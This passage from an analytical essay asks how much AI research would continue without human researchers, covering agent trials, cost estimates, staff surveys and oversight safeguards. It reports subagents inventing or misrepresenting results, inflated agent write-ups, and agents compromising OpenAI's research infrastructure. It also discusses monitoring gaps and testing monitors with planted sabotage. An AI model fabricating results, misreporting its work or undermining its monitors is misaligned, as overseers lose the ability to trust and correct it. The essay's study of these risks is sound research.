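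The agents did well at other parts of the work. The human authors thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, and the literature reviews impressed them. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical problem, though nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers found no significant cheating. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every instance.

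That honesty contrasts with the inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's trial. One possible reason is that agents can easily raise a number by repeating a training run, but have no equally easy way to satisfy a critical reviewer. The agents in the shadow evaluation also had explicit instructions to double-check their subagents' work.

People intervened three times. They worked around a software bug that kept crashing the agents, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. The extension matters most for an experiment that removes human researchers, because without it the work would have ended with the drafts the agents had already submitted, which their own reviewer considered too weak.

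The design may have made the agents look worse in some respects. They had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check their work.

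Newer tests suggest that the difficulty remains. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark on which five models tried 25 machine-learning research problems in November. The agents had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

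### Help with long tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on its everyday research, in which people still take part but agents do much of the work. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

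The figure doesn't measure how many of those tasks would have failed without help, because a person who corrects an agent after ten minutes never finds out whether it would have corrected itself within an hour. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 50, with people stepping in on 30 of those 50. If every intervention was essential, the agents would have finished only 20 tasks alone, and their retained share would be 40%. If the interventions only saved time, the agents would have finished all 50.

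The retained share could also be an overestimate, because researchers decide which jobs to hand over and how to describe them. OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, even now. An agent could therefore finish every task in the sample without help and still need people to assign the next one.

Human help with broken experiments seems to be disappearing at OpenAI without a planned trial. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that teams held for this purpose, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have also fallen, apparently because researchers now ask agents. OpenAI did not measure whether experiments now take more or less time to fix, but researchers would presumably have gone back to the human experts if the agents' advice had been much worse.

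### Why agents do better with a score

In Wen and colleagues' trial, an agent could train a model in under two hours and find out whether its idea had worked, and it didn't have to define success itself. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to judge for themselves when they had answered the question, and they concluded too early that they had.

But poor judgement of results cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and the human authors agreed. There were only two papers, both bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. The agents had been told that their work was inadequate and had time to start again, but they kept revising the same papers. A bad review doesn't show which of many possible changes would help, whereas a quick, reliable score lets an agent try dozens of them and keep whichever works.

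This kind of search needs attempts that use few resources and small gains that add up, and Karpathy's agent had both. The agents in the Epoch AI trial had a score, but they needed one large improvement over an already strong method, and combining familiar techniques did not produce it. Whether agents can make progress through many small changes may therefore matter more than whether the problem has a score. An open-ended question usually requires a change of plan at some point, and the agents in the shadow evaluation were weakest at changing plans.

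The trials also set very different standards for the human side, which exaggerates the contrast.

| Trial | What the agents had | What people had done |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Nine agents for five days | Two researchers tuned existing methods for seven days |
| Karpathy's tuning run | One agent for two days | Karpathy had tuned the same project by hand |
| Owen and Bye | 3,000 hours of processor time for each model | Eleven researchers had published a successful new method |
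| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* | Six days and $3,000 of model use for each question | Two teams had each spent months on a conference paper |

The agents looked best when compared with a week of human work and worst when compared with finished projects. Finished projects are also an unusually successful sample, because researchers rarely publish the ones that fail. Suppose only one human project in four achieves the gain reported in a published paper and the other three achieve nothing. The average human project then achieves 25% of that gain. An agent that reliably achieves 15% looks poor next to the paper but reaches 60% of the human average. The true success rate of human projects is unknown, so 15% could be anything from very poor to fairly respectable.

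### From one problem to a whole company

None of these trials had a comparison group in which researchers worked with the same agents, compute and time. Adding one would measure the share of progress retained without researchers on the problem tested. Estimating that share for a whole company would also require knowing how its different kinds of research combine to produce overall progress.

Suppose 60% of a company's research consists of problems with a good score, on which agents alone work at the full pace, and 40% is open-ended, on which they work at a tenth of that pace. If the two kinds of work add up, the company's retained share is 64%. If they are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it is 22%. They could be complements if open-ended research supplies the problems that the rest of the company works on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* acknowledges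 that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research, so even the 60% used here is a guess.

People also made the agents' task easier by choosing the questions. In the Epoch AI trial and the shadow evaluation, people had already answered the question, so they knew that a few months of work on it could produce a useful result. A company without researchers would have to find such questions among many that are trivial, impossible or no longer relevant. An agent could match people on every question in these trials and still waste most of its compute if it had to choose the questions itself.

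Six days is also too short for slow-acting contributions to matter. In the earlier model of delayed losses, with a time constant of six months, only about 3% of the eventual loss appears by the sixth day. Even a loss that would eventually reach 40% of progress would then be only 1.3 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with one or two projects in each arm.

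## Cost, safety and substitutes for a trial inside an AI company

A company-wide trial would take months and involve research the company needs, so if the agents worked badly, the company would lose progress as well as compute. This helps explain why Cotra predicts in Planned Obsolescence that no company would bother to hand its research to barely adequate agents. The losses could still be large now. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November assessment, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers describe "signs of life".

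### The cost of a limited trial

If a company withdraws people from only part of its research, it loses roughly this much progress:

share of research × length of trial × slowdown

Suppose a company withdraws its people from 20% of its research for six months, and that part slows by 50%. The company would lose 0.2 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.6 months of progress, or about 18 days. On the recent trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, that would be about 1.5 points.

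This assumes that the other 80% carries on as before. If the two parts are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, perhaps because the unstaffed projects supply training data to the rest, the whole company slows by 17% instead of 10% and loses a month. The company could recover some of the loss by giving the withdrawn researchers work outside the trial.

The trial delays research most when the agents are weakest. If they had only just become adequate and retained 5% of progress, the same trial would delay research by 1.14 months. A company that waits until a trial would cause little delay will therefore miss the moment when its agents first become adequate.

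### What the answer is worth

The trial is worth its cost to the company only if the result could change a decision. Anthropic already has a safety policy that depends on how much AI contributes to its research. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic reaches when capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A trial would measure how much research would continue without people, which the threshold doesn't cover.

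To see what that might be worth, imagine a company considering stricter controls on its agents. The controls would slow research by 10% for a year, a loss of 1.2 months of progress. The company needs them only if its agents could run the research alone, which it considers 30% likely. It would give up ten months of progress to avoid needing the controls and not having them.

Without a trial, the company should introduce the controls, since it would lose three months on average by going without them. A trial that was always right would let the company skip the controls 70% of the time, saving 0.84 months on average, which is more than the 0.6 months lost to running the trial. A trial that was right only 80% of the time would save just 0.14 months and wouldn't be worth running. A company could repeat this calculation with its own numbers to find how accurate a trial has to be.

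Even a precise trial would answer only part of the safety question. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because its model could not fully automate the work. METR objects in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that progress could accelerate enormously while people still set the overall direction. A company in that position might have a low retained share and still face serious risks.

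Much of the benefit would also go to people outside the company. Chan and colleagues point out that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. But they expect companies to find comparisons between AI-only and mixed teams awkward to publish, whichever team wins. A clear win for the mixed teams could undermine a company's marketing of its agents, and a win for AI alone could alarm the public about unemployment or uncontrollable AI progress.

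OpenAI might want the results of such a trial anyway, because it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, it intends that system to work under human supervision, so the company could reach its goal while still needing people.

### Oversight during the trial

Researchers notice errors and harmful behaviour during their ordinary work, so withdrawing them also removes a safeguard. For example, removing Anthropic's human code reviewers would clear a bottleneck but also end their checks.

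Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. A company with enough skilled people and good tools can still have a gap if it skips checks to save time or money.

Removing researchers can increase the need for oversight while reducing how much of it happens. In a hypothetical example, a group's work needs 200 careful checks a week and its researchers carry out 150, leaving a gap of 50. After they leave, the work needs 240 checks because agents now make decisions that people used to make. The remaining monitors manage 60, so the gap grows to 180. The researchers may also understand the code less well when they return, which would make errors harder for them to spot.

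Automation can also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave detailed logs, and that a company can monitor them continuously in ways that would be impractical or unacceptable with staff. The company could also ask some of the withdrawn researchers to work as monitors. These researchers would know the code well but might be tempted to rescue their own projects.

In Anthropic's September 2026 figures, a person saw about one in 2,000 of the agent transcripts that its monitors flagged. The figures don't include how many of the other flagged transcripts needed a person's attention, how much harmful behaviour the monitors missed, or which problems researchers noticed without a flag. If the researchers left, the company could still report the same number of human reviews even though its oversight had become worse.

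A company should keep some safeguards in the arm of the trial that runs without human researchers. Agents can do damage by misunderstanding their task as well as by deliberately misbehaving, and the agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July did so while its researchers were still at work. The monitors should not report to anyone who needs the trial to succeed, and they should not rely only on models closely related to the agents they watch. The agents need permission to run experiments, but not to alter the monitoring or release a model. Someone must also be able to stop the trial at any hour without first having to debate its scientific value.

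### How safeguards change the result

With these safeguards, a retained share of 80% would mean that agents under human supervision made 80% as much progress without researchers as with them. It would not be evidence that the supervision was unnecessary.

Both arms should have the same monitors and the same limits on agents. The limits may still hold back the unstaffed arm more, because researchers in the staffed arm can carry out restricted steps themselves. If a tenth of the worthwhile experiments need such a step, the unstaffed arm cannot run them, however capable its agents are. The experimenters should log every refused request so that analysts can estimate how many experiments this rules out.

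The analysts also need a rule for counting projects that the monitors stop. Suppose a company withdraws people from four projects of equal size. Three each retain 80% of their progress, and monitors stop the fourth almost immediately because its agents are behaving dangerously. The average is 80% if the analysts count only the completed projects and 60% if they count the stopped one as zero. The lower figure is closer to what the company would get by relying on those agents.

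Counting incidents is harder because removing researchers also removes people who would notice them. For example, a staffed arm with 10 incidents and an 80% detection rate would record eight, while an unstaffed arm with 20 incidents and a 30% detection rate would record six and appear safer.

Before people leave, the company could test its monitors using one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. It would tell an AI system in an isolated copy of the research environment to sabotage experiments or manipulate results, and measure how many attempts the monitors catch. This doesn't measure how often agents would try such things unprompted, and an isolated environment may not be realistic. After the trial, the same reviewers could check random samples of code, analyses and training logs from both arms. They should record how serious each defect was and how long it went unnoticed.

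### Nights, holidays and reorganisations

A company can also learn from the hours when its researchers are already away. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples data on Claude use often enough to show hourly patterns. It covers Claude's users in general, but an AI company could analyse its own research agents' logs the same way. It could count how many agents stall at night while waiting for a person, and how many overnight results researchers discard the next morning. Both numbers would probably be lower than in a real trial, because people save tasks that agents can do alone for the night.

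Holidays last longer, but are still too short to reveal most slow-acting contributions. In the earlier model with a long-run slowdown of 50%, the average slowdown over a two-week holiday would be only about 12%. People also start long jobs before they leave and may check messages while away. Because most staff take the same holidays, there is no staffed group for comparison. A company with offices in several countries could compare similar projects on days when only one office is closed, though a single day is very short.

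Reorganisations can leave a project without its researchers for weeks or months, but companies rarely choose those projects at random. They may take people off a project because it's failing, or because the difficult part is finished. Agents would look bad in the first case and good in the second, however well they worked. The company may also cut the project's compute when it moves the researchers. The most useful cases would be those where people left for reasons unrelated to the project, such as a sudden need for staff elsewhere.

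### A copied project

The closest substitute for a full trial is to copy one project and have agents work on the copy without human researchers. The company can isolate this copy from its other systems.

Copying doesn't always save much progress. If a company copied 20% of its research and took the compute from its other work, Greenblatt's rough formula implies a slowdown of 9.6%, or 0.57 months of progress lost over six months, which is almost the same as the 0.6 months in the original example. But the loss from copying doesn't grow if the agents do badly, and it shrinks if they discover something useful. A copy that used 1% of the company's compute would set the company back by less than a day of progress, though luck could decide the result of a single pair.

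### How far to trust staff surveys

Asking staff what would happen is even cheaper. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long last month's work would have taken without AI and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire. Taken literally, the medians imply that removing AI would reduce the value of their work by 29% to 50%.

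There are good reasons not to take the gains people reported to METR literally. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Two questions that should have given roughly equivalent answers did not. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew that developers in its earlier trial had badly overestimated the benefits of AI.

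The people who answered those questions could at least remember programming without AI, since they had programmed for an average of 12 years and used AI for only 19 months. Researchers have no similar experience of a laboratory without colleagues, so their guesses about one are probably worse. For example, before the trial with two unpublished papers, most collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors. Researchers might also exaggerate their own importance if they think their answers could affect their jobs.

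Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows a problem with relying on a survey for an important decision. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

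METR's review found other problems with the survey. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs to deciding whether the model had reached a particular risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up only with those five, which may have encouraged them to lower their estimates. METR notes that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic counted this as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

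For surveys, METR recommends neutral wording, larger samples and letting people give any percentage. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge gains more accurately than individual workers. A company could ask them how much progress a group would make over the next six months, as a percentage of its usual progress, if all its researchers left and the agents stayed. If the company collected the answers before a trial, it could compare them with the result and learn how much to trust later surveys.

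Another of METR's suggestions amounts to a small experiment in removing AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR thinks such answers might be more informative if respondents knew they had some chance of really losing access. That would measure dependence on AI, but a test for parity must also measure dependence on people.

### A staged plan

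A company could start by withdrawing people from one role and withdraw more only if the results justified it. This table uses invented slowdowns and assumes that each project makes up 1% of the company's research.

| People withdrawn | Length | Slowdown in those projects | Company progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role on one project | 2 months | 20% | About 3 hours |
| Everyone on one project | 6 months | 50% | About 1 day |
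| Everyone on 20 projects | 6 months | 50% | About 18 days |

Watching training runs might be a suitable first job to take away from human researchers, because agents already do parts of it well and a person can still stop a run without giving research advice. The company should begin only after its monitors have caught most planted sabotage attempts and agents have worked through several nights and a holiday without serious trouble.

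After a trial that removed one role, withdrawing everyone from one project would make sense if the monitors had coped and the analysts could measure progress reliably, even if the work had slowed considerably. But if the project had stopped completely, removing the other roles would probably teach the company little until it had better agents.

Including several projects mainly reduces the influence of luck, so the company should do so only if the single project leaves a real question unanswered. By then, the agents should have used up the inherited experiments and made some progress on their own ideas, and the company should have found no serious incident that its monitors missed. If progress varies between projects as much as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of half the average, 20 unstaffed and 20 staffed projects would be enough to detect a 50% slowdown, but not to reliably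 detect a 25% slowdown. Even this trial might therefore not show whether the company meets Cotra's definition of full automation.

Before each step, the company should publish the main measure, the planned length, the rules for human help and the conditions for stopping early. It should also publish the agents' permissions, its staff's forecasts and what it will do if the retained share turns out high or low. Doing so would make an inconvenient result harder to dismiss.

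Some details of the trial would reveal valuable research, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest that a company would want to keep them secret. The company could give outside evaluators the full plan and agree with them beforehand which results it may withhold. If the evaluators also had access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, as Anthropic plans to provide, they could check whether the company had followed the plan.
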